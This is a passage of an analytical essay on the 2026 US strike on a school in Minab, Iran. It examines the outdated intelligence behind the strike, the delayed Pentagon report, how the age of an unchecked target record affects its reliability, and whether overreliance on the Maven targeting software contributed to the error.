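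Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026), officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of the base. Sources told Reuters (2026) that the intelligence appeared to be out of date, but it was unclear how it came to be used. It may have been very old, since a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

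As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). President Trump said in June that he hadn't read the report and didn't think the United States was to blame. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials meant to hold the report back until after the midterm elections (summarised in DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026).

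The strike seems to pass the test easily if we count only the time after somebody approved the target, because buildings rarely change their use. If a building changes use once every 20 years on average and the missile flew for an hour after approval, the chance that the building became a school during the flight is about 1 in 175,000. But if nobody had checked the database entry against the building for ten years, the chance that the entry was wrong is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent.

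The test must therefore measure time from when a person last checked a reason against the facts, not from when someone last approved the target. An officer who signs off an old entry without looking at the building has set the reason again but learned nothing, like the officers in Gaza who checked only that a name belonged to a man. Recall would not have helped either, even if the crew could have redirected the missile, because nobody seems to have known of a reason to do so.

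Roorda's list includes the accuracy of the intelligence, so by that standard the planning failed. Following the steps of the cycle therefore doesn't prove that the planning was good, though this case doesn't refute the view that good planning is sufficient. A human decision a minute before launch wouldn't have saved the children either if the person had relied on the same data. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have an operator confirm that nothing in the area has changed since the planners chose the target. An operator who compared that morning's picture with one from the previous week would have seen the same playground in both, so it wouldn't have counted as a change.

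The role of AI in the error is uncertain. Investigators examined whether the Maven Smart System, which helps identify potential targets, had contributed to it, according to Samaa TV. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

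These accounts are compatible, since Maven may have worked as designed and passed on a wrong label while officers trusted the result too much. Wood considers such software more hazardous in some ways than an autonomous weapon, because people who receive a recommendation may stop judging for themselves, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon at least has to think ahead. If the leaked findings are right, Minab supports that concern, but it is not direct evidence about weapons that select their own targets, since by every published account people chose the target there.

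Speed may have mattered more than any single recommendation. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, but that pace leaves little time to question old entries. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced civilian harm. A rise in deaths could have other causes, such as more strikes.

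Software could also have made the missing check by comparing each building on the target list with recent images and sending doubtful targets back to an analyst. The play area had been visible on Google Earth for about nine years. The Pentagon has not said whether analysts warned the commander about old images, as the American manual on collateral damage requires.
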